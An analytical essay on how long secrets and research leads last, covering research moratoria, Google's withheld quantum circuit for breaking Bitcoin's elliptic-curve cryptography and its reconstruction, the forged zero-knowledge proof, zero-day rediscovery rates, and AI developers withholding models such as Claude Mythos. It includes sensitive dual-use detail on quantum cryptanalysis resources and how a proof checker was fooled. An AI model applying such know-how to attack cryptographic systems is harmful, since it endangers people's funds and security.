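In the early 1970s biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some feared that an altered microbe might escape and spread disease. In July 1974 eleven American scientists led by Paul Berg of Stanford publicly asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments. The following February, researchers met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to go ahead under strict safety rules, ending a seven-month pause. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health issued formal rules that matched safety precautions to the risk of each experiment.

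The agreement was less orderly than its reputation suggests. The historian Luis Campos told Ornes that Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and that the meeting began to set guidelines only after lawyers mentioned liability. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 request, later opposed the restrictions because they rested on "unknown and unquantifiable dangers".

Berg's group asked scientists to put off experiments they could already do and badly wanted to do. The scientists complied, knowing that the delay would probably be short. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" asks scientists to give up less now but offers no similar prospect of resuming work. It argues that safety rules would not be enough, because laboratories have accidents and someone could later remove any weakness built into the bacteria.

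### Does a moratorium outlast a secret?

The pauses that scientists have agreed among themselves were short, lasting seven months for recombinant DNA and a year for bird flu. GCHQ's and IBM's leads in cryptography lasted longer, from about three to sixteen years, and ended when outsiders made the same discoveries. The biologists, however, chose when to resume, so the length of a pause mostly reflects how long its participants wanted to wait and is weak evidence of how long they could have waited.

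It is also hard to know whether everyone complied. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity researcher at King's College London, told Zadeh that many papers appeared as soon as the American government lifted its three-year funding pause in 2017, as if work had continued in the background. Those papers are weak evidence of cheating, since officials had allowed about half the affected projects to continue.

Joining a moratorium risks giving up the kind of advantage over rivals that keeping a secret usually brings. The temptation to break a moratorium should be weaker for mirror bacteria, which would have few uses and could kill their makers. Kalra and colleagues still see three kinds of people who might try to make them: those who reject the warnings, those who think they can control the risk, and those who want a weapon. Lentzos wants funders and journals to enforce the limits, which would put pressure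 on academics but not on a secret weapons programme.

The restraint on mirror life reaches two years in December 2026. That record is little evidence of how long it will last, because the technology is still ten to thirty years away, according to *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026). Adamala's team did give up funded work. The first test of the wider agreement will probably be Zhu's research, since a laboratory could make a mirror ribosome well before anyone could attempt a whole bacterium.

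## Can a result be announced while its method stays secret?

On 31 March 2026 Google announced a way for a future quantum computer to break the cryptography that protects Bitcoin using far fewer resources than earlier methods. It published the resources the attack would need and a mathematical proof that the method existed, but kept the method secret. A French researcher published a method about as good 62 days later. In 2008 and 2017, security researchers who announced a flaw before explaining it kept the explanation secret for two weeks at most.

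### What the circuits compute

Elliptic curve cryptography depends on a rule for "adding" two points on a curve to get a third. Bitcoin uses the curve y² = x³ + 7 and does the curve arithmetic modulo a 256-bit prime, keeping only the remainder after division by that prime. A private key is a number k, and the matching public key is the point Q found by adding together k copies of a fixed point P. Computing Q from k is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover k from Q on an ordinary computer. Anyone who could recover k could spend the owner's coins.

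A large quantum computer could find k with an algorithm that Peter Shor published in 1994. The algorithm adds u copies of P to v copies of Q for a vast range of values of u and v at once, and interference between the results reveals k. Almost all the work is point addition. Google's version handles sixteen bits of u or v at a time. This would take 32 additions, but shortcuts reduce the number to 28.

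To add (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), the computer first finds the slope of the line through them, λ = (y₂ − y₁)/(x₂ − x₁). The new point has x₃ = λ² − x₁ − x₂ and y₃ = λ(x₁ − x₃) − y₁. The division takes the most computation, because modulo p it requires a version of Euclid's algorithm, which a quantum computer must run reversibly, without throwing away intermediate results.

Researchers measure the resources a quantum attack needs in logical qubits, which are error-corrected units of quantum memory, and Toffoli gates, the slow operations that largely determine the running time. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports two circuits for a single point addition. One uses 1,175 qubits and at most 2.7 million Toffoli gates, and the other uses 1,425 qubits and at most 2.1 million. Looking up stored points adds about 200,000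 gates per addition, so with the first circuit the whole attack takes 28 additions of about 2.9 million gates each, or about 81 million gates. The best earlier design for speed needed about 200 million gates and twice as many qubits. Another earlier design needed only 1,100 qubits but more than 100 billion gates.

Google estimated that a machine with half a million physical qubits could find a private key about nine minutes after receiving the public key. Nobody had built a machine anywhere near that size.

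### A proof without the circuit

Google's researchers had published their earlier attacks in full, and Craig Gidney intended to do the same with the new method he found around the middle of 2025. In *The French have the Quantum Circuits*, Gidney (2026) recalls that others objected. They argued that if quantum computers able to break codes arrived within a few years, some companies, especially hardware makers, might not have replaced their cryptography in time, and a published circuit could help attackers more than defenders.

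Babbush and colleagues still wanted to publish how much computing power a quantum attack would need. People who overestimated it might put off switching to post-quantum cryptography, which uses methods designed to resist quantum computers. They compromised by using a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly*, Babbush and Neven (2026) said that Google had consulted the American government, and they urged other teams to do the same.

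Tartaglia had feared that a single solved cubic would give away his rule, but Google showed that its circuit worked without revealing any of it. Its researchers wrote a program that takes a circuit as private input, runs it on test problems and counts its qubits and gates. An ordinary computer can run this program because the circuit performs point addition, which is ordinary arithmetic even on a quantum computer. A tool called SP1 then produced a short proof that the program had run correctly on some circuit and had confirmed the claimed limits on qubits and gates. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the circuit.

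Google could have cheated by choosing test problems that suited a faulty circuit. To rule this out, the program generates 9,024 problems from the circuit file, using a function with unpredictable output, so any change to the circuit changes the test. A circuit that gave wrong answers for 1 per cent of inputs would pass with probability 0.99⁹⁰²⁴, or about 1 in 2¹³⁰. Rarer errors do not matter much, because Shor's algorithm tolerates them.

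### The forged proof

In April the security company Trail of Bits published a rival proof for a circuit with 1,164 qubits and no Toffoli gates, though no such circuit existed. *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* explains how the company exploited two bugs in Google's program.

To save computing time, Google had switched off a check on the format of the circuit file. This let Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits replace the code for each Toffoli gate with an invalid one, so the program performed almost six million Toffoli gates without counting them. A second bug let him use the same qubit as both the input and the output of a gate, which reset it to zero. Erasing information this way is impossible in a real quantum circuit, but it let Ryan use ordinary arithmetic, which was much easier to design. Even with both bugs, his first version needed 1,288 qubits, and he had to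 adapt a space-saving technique from 2003 to get below Google's figure.

Google fixed the program, and the bugs did not affect the company's claims about its own circuits. But until the fix, nobody could have told a genuine proof from a forged one by checking it. People who believed Google were also trusting its reputation and its software. Ryan found the bugs only because Google had published the program and clear instructions for using it.

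### Schrottenloher's reconstruction

On 1 June André Schrottenloher, a cryptographer at Inria in Rennes, published a complete design with working code. Schrottenloher (2026), in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms*, gives these figures beside Google's:

| Circuit | Qubits, one addition | Toffoli gates, one addition | Toffoli gates, whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|
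| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | At most 2.7 million | 81 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.4 million | 72 million |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | At most 2.1 million | 64 million |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.9 million | 58 million |

Schrottenloher's circuits use about 1.5 per cent more qubits than Google's and roughly a tenth fewer gates. Google published only upper limits, so its circuits may be slightly better than the table shows. But Gidney, who knew the real numbers, agreed that Schrottenloher had improved the gate count a little.

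Schrottenloher took his main idea from an earlier Google paper, *Verifiable Quantum Advantage via Optimized DQI Circuits* (Khattar, Shutty and colleagues, 2025), which described a more efficient way to run Euclid's algorithm as part of an unrelated quantum algorithm. Gidney and Babbush co-wrote the paper, and its abstract mentioned that the technique would also help with Shor's algorithm for discrete logarithms, the problem of finding k. Gidney says the paper came out four months before the announcement, but it is dated 9 October 2025, almost six months before.

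The technique is to record the steps of Euclid's algorithm and replay them on another number. The algorithm starts with a pair of numbers. If the second number is even, the circuit halves it. If it is odd, the circuit swaps the two numbers if the first is larger. It then subtracts the first from the second and halves the result. For example, (13, 5) → (5, 4) → (5, 2) → (5, 1) → (1, 2) → (1, 1) → (1, 0). The circuit keeps only a record of the steps it took.

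Reversing those steps from (1, 0) leads back to (13, 5). Starting from (3, 0) instead leads to (39, 15), which is (0, 2) modulo 13, and 2 is 3 × 5 modulo 13. Replaying the record for 5 therefore multiplies 3 by 5, and replaying it in the other direction would divide by 5. Older circuits had to keep extra numbers in memory throughout the calculation. Schrottenloher saved more space by compressing the record. Each step has three possible forms, so three steps have 27 combinations, which fit into five bits instead of six.

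### Gidney's case for publishing

Gidney congratulated Schrottenloher the same day and wrote that his team had not expected the secret to last the year. They had known that anyone who read their earlier papers could work it out. He thinks such secrets are hard to keep in general, because designers build all such circuits from the same parts, and an improvement to one part helps with many circuits. In October 2026, *Streaming Regev's Quantum Factoring Algorithm* applied the same record-and-replay method to a different problem, factoring. To protect the elliptic curve circuit, Google would have had to withhold its useful work on other algorithms too.

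Gidney gives three more reasons why such secrets fail. Announcing a secret attracts people to the problem, and quantum computing is such a small field that publicity could multiply the number working on it a hundredfold. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. Finally, criminals or hostile governments learn from the announcement whom to threaten for the details. Gidney concludes, "We should just publish openly."

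The publicity led the company Eigen Labs to open a public contest in late May to improve the point-addition circuit, with entries tested by Google's method. Long, Pender and colleagues (2026) report in *ECDSA.Fail* that more than a hundred people took part with the help of AI agents. By 26 July the best entry used 1,151 qubits and 1.3 million gates, but it solved a slightly easier version of the problem. An adapted circuit closer to Google's needed 1,162 qubits and 1.7 million gates, still fewer of both than Google's own.

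The contest is weaker evidence that outsiders, or AI agents, could have found the key idea from the announcement alone. A companion paper, *Efficient Record-and-Replay Arithmetic for Quantum Elliptic-Curve Point Addition* (2026), reports that participants adopted the record-and-replay design only after Schrottenloher published it.

It is also hard to tell how much the announcement helped Schrottenloher. The clue had been public for almost six months and nobody was known to have used it this way, and he succeeded within two months of learning that a better circuit existed. But he was already an expert on the problem and had co-written the paper on the 1,100-qubit design, so he might soon have found the new one anyway.

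### Ivezic's case that laboratories will say nothing

Marin Ivezic, a consultant who helps organisations prepare for quantum attacks, changed his mind about Google's experiment. On 2 April, in the mailing-list discussion *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?* (2026), he called the zero-knowledge proof responsible and arguably stronger than peer review for this kind of claim. After the forgery and the reconstruction, he agreed with Gidney that researchers should publish, in *Google's Secret Quantum Circuits for Breaking ECC Reproduced and Improved* (2026).

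In a later essay, *The Coming CRQC Blackout*, Ivezic (2026) predicts that lawyers and security officials will learn from the episode that partial disclosure fails, and will choose silence. Schrottenloher knew that a solution existed, roughly what resources it required and whose papers to read. A laboratory that announces nothing gives outsiders none of this information. American export controls already require a licence to share some quantum technology with certain foreign nationals, and IBM kept differential cryptanalysis to itself for sixteen years. Ivezic has heard rumours that companies are already withholding results, but he says he cannot verify them.

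Gidney's own dates partly support this argument. He kept his method quiet for about ten months, and no outsider is known to have matched it in that time. After Google announced the result, the method stayed secret for two more months. But silence would have been less useful against the groups already working on the problem. In July, *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (2026) described a circuit that needs only 835 qubits but about two billion gates for the whole attack. Laboratories could probably hide progress in building and controlling quantum computers for longer, because outsiders would need similar machines to repeat it.

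Silence would hurt defenders too. They could no longer judge from published papers how close an attack was, and a sudden lack of papers might alarm rivals, as it had alarmed Flerov in 1942. Ivezic also expects fraudsters to claim secret breakthroughs and blame export controls for their lack of evidence. He suggests asking anyone who claims to have broken a code to demonstrate it on a public challenge, which they could do without revealing their method.

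### Is this like the Frisch–Peierls memorandum?

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas, had expected this kind of secrecy. Around the end of 2025, he recalled in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that Frisch and Peierls had not published their 1940 estimate of the uranium needed for a bomb. He warned that people estimating the resources a quantum attack requires would also stop publishing at some point, and that they might have stopped already.

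Aaronson thought of the comparison again when he heard about Google's plan. But in *Quantum computing bombshells that are not April Fools*, posted the day after the announcement, he wrote that the security experts he most respected had pushed back strongly. They told him that their field had decades of experience with such decisions, and "the answer is that you publish". If publishing frightened people who still used vulnerable systems, they said, perhaps those people needed the fright. Aaronson also doubted that hiding the circuit would help for long.

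The experts' objection is persuasive because defenders can act on the warning. Nobody in 1940 could have used the estimate to protect a city from an atomic bomb, but a bank that learns how few resources a quantum attack would need can change its cryptography. The comparison is also a poor fit for Google's decision, because Frisch and Peierls kept their estimate secret, while Google published its estimate and withheld the method for achieving it.

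Jeffrey Burdges made a more practical objection in the mailing-list discussion, which was that a government-backed attacker could always hire people to reproduce the result. Any organisation able to build a large enough quantum computer could presumably afford to hire them.

### The DNS flaw and ROCA

In 2008 the American security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates website names into the numerical addresses of computers. Attackers could use the flaw to plant false addresses and send people to fake sites. On 8 July Microsoft, Cisco and other companies released fixes together. Kaminsky asked other researchers not to speculate in public until he explained the flaw at a conference on 6 August. On 21 July, 13 days into the planned 29 days of secrecy, the German researcher Thomas Dullien published a largely correct guess, and a security firm that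 already knew the details then posted them by mistake.

The second case is ROCA, a flaw in software from the chipmaker Infineon that produced weak RSA keys. Researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic and their colleagues reported it to Infineon in February 2017. They announced the flaw on 16 October, along with a tool for finding weak keys, but withheld the method of attack until a conference on 2 November. According to a reader's comment on Aaronson's post, outsiders reconstructed the method within a week. The tool gave them a strong clue, since it had to contain the pattern that made the keys recognisable.

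| Case | Announced without the method | Outsider has the method | Time | Could attackers use it at once? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DNS flaw | 8 July 2008 | 21 July 2008 | 13 days | Yes |
| ROCA | 16 October 2017 | October 2017 | Within a week | Yes |
| Google's circuits | 31 March 2026 | 1 June 2026 | 62 days | No, without a large quantum computer |

Kaminsky's 13 days were useful because administrators could install a fix before most attackers understood the flaw. With ROCA, the eight months before the announcement, when Infineon could prepare fixes in private, mattered more than the week after it. The announcement and the tool then let people find and replace weak keys. Estonia had issued about 750,000 affected identity cards, and on 3 November it suspended their certificates until the cards' owners updated them.

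Google's secret lasted the longest, but it probably protected people the least, because no attacker could have used the circuits during those two months and replacing the world's elliptic curve cryptography will take years. The announcement gave defenders a credible warning that an attack would need fewer computing resources than they had thought. Publishing the circuits would have given them the same warning and let them check it without relying on the proof software.

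## What sets how long a secret lasts?

How long a finding stays secret depends mainly on how many outsiders could discover it, how fast they are approaching it, and how likely insiders are to reveal it. Researchers have measured rediscovery on a large scale only for software flaws, where the main estimates range from about 6 to 22 per cent. The evidence in other fields is much thinner. In July 2026, two teams using the same AI model proved the same result and submitted their papers about three hours apart, which suggests that shared tools can make rediscovery much faster.

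### Lists of simultaneous discoveries

The sociologists Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. They argued that an invention becomes inevitable once the knowledge it needs is available, whoever makes it. For example, the writer Brian Potter, quoted in (Roughly) Daily, notes that Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent in 1876 a few hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, and that Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959.

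In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton argued that simultaneous discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries seem to have only one discoverer because the others gave up when they saw the result in print. If he was right, withheld findings should be rediscovered more often than published ones, since rivals who see no publication have no reason to stop. For example, academics reinvented public-key encryption while GCHQ was keeping its own discovery of it secret.

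The lists cannot show how often this happens, because they contain only the coincidences. Nobody has made a list of discoveries that nobody else was close to making. The lists also depend on what counts as the same invention. Kevin Kelly's *Progression of the Inevitable* cites a count of 23 people who invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, but few of those bulbs were practical enough to sell. Kelly points out that convincing proof of inevitability would require rerunning history.

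### Rediscovered software flaws

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets an attacker manipulate a program, and an exploit is code that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability with no public fix. Intelligence agencies keep some zero-days secret so they can break into computers, but this does the public more harm than good if criminals soon find the same flaws.

RAND obtained a private group's records of more than 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. More than half of the flaws were still unknown to the public, so Ablon and Bogart (2017), in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, used survival analysis, which treats the time such a flaw has stayed secret so far as a minimum. The estimated average life was 6.9 years. About a quarter of the exploits lasted no more than a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. No feature of a flaw reliably predicted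 how long it would last.

They also estimated that outsiders find and disclose 5.7 per cent of a stockpile within a year. This looks low compared with the lifetimes, because at that rate only about 8 per cent of the exploits would have ended within a year and a half, when in fact a quarter did.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reported higher figures, drawn from software makers' records. It counted serious flaws that at least two parties had found before the public learned of them.

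| Software | Serious flaws | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

For Chrome and Android, more than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The table uses the corrected version of the paper by Herr and colleagues, published in October 2017. They removed a thought experiment from the July version, which suggested that flaws kept secret by the American government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They also removed duplicate reports that came from one person or from Google's automated testing, which lowered the rediscovery rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points.

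The two studies' results differ partly because they looked at different flaws. RAND studied flaws that skilled specialists had found and kept to themselves. The flaws Herr and colleagues studied were all known to the software makers, so they probably included more that were easy to find. Companies also pay rewards for reports, which draws many people to the same code. The studies also counted matches differently. Herr and colleagues counted a match between any two finders, while RAND counted only flaws from one group's collection that somebody else made public. A match between any two people in a crowd is much more likely than a match with one particular person.

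Both studies miss some rediscoveries. Hardly anyone reports a flaw again once a fix is out, so the software makers' records capture rediscoveries for only a short period, perhaps as little as a week for some projects. Records can also be incomplete. For example, two groups found Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one.

Criminals and spies who find a flaw usually keep quiet about it, so an enemy could have it for years before it becomes public. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that RAND measured how often flaws become public, whereas critics of government stockpiles worry more about whether an enemy has the same flaw, which is what an agency needs to know.

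### The Pentagon's one-year rule

Nobody has comparable figures for military secrets. The closest thing to an estimate here is a guess by a Pentagon task force on secrecy, set up in late 1969, that tightly controlled information would stay unknown to potential enemies for perhaps five years on average (Defense Science Board, 1970). Frederick Seitz, who had helped forecast the Soviet bomb in 1946, chaired the task force, and Edward Teller was a member. They advised against relying on secrecy for more than one year where the information was vital, because others could discover it independently or obtain it by spying.

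This was the judgement of experienced people, who openly called it a guess and were not consistent about it. According to the report's summary, classified information is unlikely to remain secure for as long as five years. But if secrets end at a steady rate and last five years on average, more than a third last longer than that.

The one-year limit is a sensible planning rule, since Moscow had the plutonium bomb's design before the first test. But it underestimates how long some of the best-documented secrets lasted. The Soviets took about three years to find the central idea of the hydrogen bomb, and IBM kept differential cryptanalysis secret for sixteen years.

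The task force thought secrecy worked best close to production, for detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques. It wanted most documents declassified automatically after one to five years and believed the Pentagon could cut the amount of classified technical information by up to 90 per cent.

### How often do insiders talk?

*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) models leaks to show that huge scientific cover-ups would soon collapse. In the model, everyone who knows a secret has the same small chance, p, of exposing it in any year, deliberately or by accident. If N people know, the chance that none of them exposes it in a year is (1 − p)ᴺ.

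Grimes estimated p from three scandals that insiders exposed:

| Secret | People who knew, at most | Years until exposure | Estimated leaks per million people per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSA internet surveillance | 30,000 | 6 | 4 |
| Tuskegee study, which left men's syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 4 |
| Flawed FBI forensic tests | 500 | 6 | 245 |

At the lowest rate, a secret has a 95 per cent chance of lasting five years only if no more than about 2,500 people know it. For 25 years the limit is about 500.

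The formula uses the chance of at least one leak in a year as if it were the average number of leaks, so its leak rate can never exceed one a year. Grimes calculated that 714,000 drug-company employees could hide a cure for cancer for 3.2 years before the chance of exposure reached 95 per cent, but his own value of p implies about one year. For a few thousand people the error is negligible. In the 2016 version, the chance that a secret had already come out could also fall as the people who knew it died, which is impossible. His later paper, *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, corrects this by adding up the risk over time.

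The choice of cases matters more, because all three secrets came out. Grimes accepts that this may make his leak rates too high. The Enigma codebreakers at Bletchley Park largely kept quiet from 1945 to 1974. A group that size would have about a one-in-three chance of doing so at his lowest rate, and almost none at the FBI rate.

A fixed p also leaves out people's reasons for talking. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" when its members stand to gain a lot and lose little by defecting. A codebreaker bound by the Official Secrets Act had a lot to lose. The people in Grimes's three cases were hiding misconduct or mass surveillance, so some of them had a moral reason to speak out that a scientist guarding a cipher might not have.

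Spying also makes the model hard to apply to science. Grimes counts a leak only if it exposes the secret publicly, but a spy such as Klaus Fuchs can give a rival the finding long before that happens.

### A simple survival model

A simple formula can combine rediscovery and leaks. Suppose k outside groups are each able to make a finding, and each has the same yearly rate r of doing so. Leaks to outsiders occur at a yearly rate L. If all these events are independent and the rates stay constant, the total rate is kr + L, and the chance that the secret survives for t years is

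exp(−(kr + L)t)

Half of such secrets would outlast the median life, which is 0.69 divided by the total rate. When r is low, it is close to a yearly probability, so r = 0.05 means each group has roughly a one-in-twenty chance of making the finding in a year.

| Situation | k | r | L | Median life | Median life with no leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 6.9 years | 13.9 years |
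| Five rivals | 5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 2.3 years | 2.8 years |
| Five rivals after an existence signal | 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 8 months | 8 months |

The inputs are illustrative and do not come from data. The first median matches RAND's average life for an exploit only by coincidence.

With one rival, stopping all leaks doubles how long the secret lasts. With five rivals, it adds less than six months, because five-sixths of secrets already end through rediscovery. In the third row, each rival works four times as fast after learning that the problem has a solution, so stopping all leaks would add only about two weeks. Google's announcement of its quantum circuits may have sped up others' work in this way, though one reconstruction after 62 days is not enough to tell by how much.

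A single case is poor evidence for r in general. Del Ferro's rule for cubic equations went about twenty years without a known rediscovery. If the rate of rediscovery was constant, that gap is statistically compatible with anything from one rediscovery every five years to one every eight hundred years.

### Where the model fails

Rates of discovery are rarely constant. A finding can be out of reach for decades and then become easy within weeks. Nobody could have measured the neutrons from fission before December 1938, because nobody knew fission existed, but two teams had detected them by the following March.

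The rate can also appear to fall because the secrets that are easiest to rediscover end first. A flaw that has stayed secret for five years is therefore probably harder to find than a new one. RAND's figures fit this pattern. At a constant rate with an average life of 6.9 years, the first quarter of the exploits would have taken two years to end, but they ended within a year and a half.

For some secrets, such as Britain's reading of Enigma messages, r is zero. For others, k is hard to count because rivals may be working in secret too. Leaks and rediscovery also aren't really separate, because every rival can learn from even a vague leak that the problem is worth attempting.

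The assumption that rivals' chances of success are independent is becoming especially doubtful. If five groups are all waiting for the same tool, none may make much progress until it arrives, and then all five may succeed within days.

### Two proofs on the same day

Unclonable encryption relies on the impossibility of perfectly copying an unknown quantum state. The sender encrypts a message in quantum particles. An attacker may process the particles and divide the result between two accomplices, who cannot communicate afterwards. Both accomplices then learn the key, and the attack succeeds only if both can read the message. For a one-bit message, they can always get at least a 50% chance of success, for instance by giving one accomplice all the particles and having the other guess.

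Cryptographers wanted an efficient scheme that kept attackers extremely close to that half without further assumptions. In the new scheme, the key is a randomly chosen measurement on n quantum bits, one of 4ⁿ − 1 possibilities. The sender prepares the quantum bits so that this measurement reveals the message. The proof shows that if both accomplices guess better than chance, they must also disagree often, so they rarely succeed together. Their chance of success is at most

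½ + ½√(2ⁿ/(4ⁿ − 1))

With 20 quantum bits, that is 50.05 per cent.

In July 2026, Seyoon Ragavan of MIT and Amit Sahai of UCLA heard a speaker at an institute in Berkeley raise an open problem, according to Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem*. Ragavan had tried and failed to solve it a couple of years earlier. This time he gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, a new OpenAI model, and checked its progress every two hours. Sahai and Prabhanjan Ananth of UC Santa Barbara used the same model through software that made it propose and criticise solutions. Sahai and Ananth submitted their paper first, and Ragavan submitted his three hours and 18 minutes later, before either was public.

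*Efficient Unclonable Encryption from Pauli Eigenstates* (Ragavan, 2026) describes the two constructions and proofs as "essentially identical", apart from one step and some differences in presentation. The teams later merged their work. *Unconditional Unclonable Encryption* (Ananth, Ragavan and Sahai, 2026) credits the model with both the construction and the proof.

The three-hour gap is less of a coincidence than it seems, because the teams heard the question at the same event. If each had finished at a random moment in the same year, the chance of such a small gap would be about 1 in 1,300. Within the same two weeks, it would be about 1 in 50. The case also attracted attention because the gap was so small.

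The model was not the only reason the problem was ready to be solved. A group including Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa had already published a very similar scheme without a full proof. Ananth and colleagues also mention another team that was independently studying a family of schemes including theirs. *Decisional Monogamy-of-Entanglement for Coset States and Applications to Unclonable Cryptography* (2026) lists four papers with results close to its own, including that team's. Ogburn and Thomas would have expected several teams to be working on such similar problems. But the model probably explains why both teams succeeded about two weeks after hearing the question, and why their proofs were so alike.

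Something similar could be happening with software flaws. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered even when both parties found it with the same tool, since attackers can use that tool too. Their data and RAND's end by 2017, long before people could ask an AI model to search code for flaws. Rediscovery is probably faster now wherever many people give the same model the same code.

If Ananth and Sahai had kept their proof to themselves, it would have stayed exclusive for only a few hours, because anyone could use the model that found it. A company that made the same discovery with an unreleased model might have kept it secret until its rivals had an equally good model.

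## How long have AI developers kept models and methods to themselves?

In the best-documented cases, AI developers kept their lead for between a few weeks and six months after announcing a model or method. Two graduates published a copy of OpenAI's GPT-2 six months after its announcement in 2019. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, published a recipe for reasoning models four months after OpenAI released its first reasoning model. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos Preview model because it was so good at hacking. A rival made a similar advance that month, and by the end of August anyone could download a model that built working attacks on its own. These periods exclude the time the developer had the model before announcing it.

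### Withheld models and withheld methods

Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their best models without giving customers the weights. Customers send questions to the company's computers and get answers back, so the company can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model. A developer can't do these things with an open-weight model, because people run their own copies.

A developer can withhold a model, so that the public cannot use it even through the company's computers, or withhold the method used to train it, including the data, the rewards and the order of the steps. A company can sell a model and still keep its method secret. Someone who steals the weights can use the model at once but may not know how to make a better one. Training a model still takes chips, data and time, even for someone who knows the method.

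### GPT-2 and LLaMA

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue almost any text a user gave it. OpenAI published the design but released only a small version, because it feared people would use the full model to write fake news and spam. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model on 5 November.

OpenAI had also withheld the training text, but said in its paper that the text came from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and rated well. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, recent graduates of Brown University, collected a similar set and trained a model of the same size with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. They published the model on 22 August, 189 days after OpenAI's announcement and 75 days before OpenAI released its own. Other groups had replicated GPT-2 sooner but with less publicity, and OpenAI wrote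 on 20 August that it had spoken to more than five of them. OpenAI's exclusive period was therefore shorter than six months, and its length depended more on who would pay for the computing than on any gap in what others knew about the method.

Meta tried a different kind of restricted release in February 2023, when it offered the weights of its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Within about a week, somebody had posted them on the forum 4chan, The Verge reported. Every approved researcher had a complete copy, so any one of them could end the restriction, carelessly or deliberately.

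### The method behind o1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that wrote out a long chain of reasoning before it answered. OpenAI said that it had trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns rewards. It did not publish the details of the training. It also hid the raw reasoning from users, partly to protect its competitive advantage. But rivals could learn from the announcement that the approach worked and roughly what it involved.

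DeepSeek published its R1 model on 20 January 2025, with the weights and a paper on the method. It gave a model mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. For each problem the model wrote a group of answers, and each answer got a score relative to the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose the model writes four answers and only one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average (0.25) from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation (0.43) gives the right answer a score of about +1.7 and the others about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to write answers like the right one. DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, learned this way without any worked examples of reasoning. Its score on a hard American school mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

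Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, wrote that DeepSeek had independently found some of the core ideas behind o1. DeepSeek had published the group-scoring technique in February 2024, so it was already working on related methods seven months before o1-preview came out.

OpenAI released o1-preview 130 days before DeepSeek released R1, but it had its method before then. In November 2023, Reuters reported on an OpenAI reasoning project called Q*, later renamed Strawberry, which led to o1. If the central idea was already working then, it stayed exclusive to OpenAI for about fourteen months.

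### Claude Mythos Preview

VibeCodeHQ's *Anthropic Just Launched Project Glasswing With Claude Mythos* (2026) mentions leaked materials that hinted at Anthropic's Mythos Preview model two weeks before its launch, which puts the leak in late March. On 7 April, Anthropic confirmed that the model existed and said it would not release it to the public.

The reason was the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. That day, Willison (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw, in the operating system OpenBSD, was 27 years old.

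Anthropic gave a group of companies and organisations access to Mythos through Project Glasswing so that they could look for flaws in their own products first. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Limits Mythos Model Release in Bid to Stave Off Hacks* (2026) named Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco among them. Carvão (2026), in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*, added Google, Nvidia, CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and the Linux Foundation, and put Anthropic's support at $100 million in usage credits. The AI vendor WaveSpeed also listed Broadcom and JPMorganChase, and quoted Anthropic as saying that it had no plans to make the model generally available but eventually wanted its users to have models of the same class.

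These partners could use the model but didn't receive its weights, so they couldn't leak it as LLaMA's recipients had. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic analysis of a later Chinese model.

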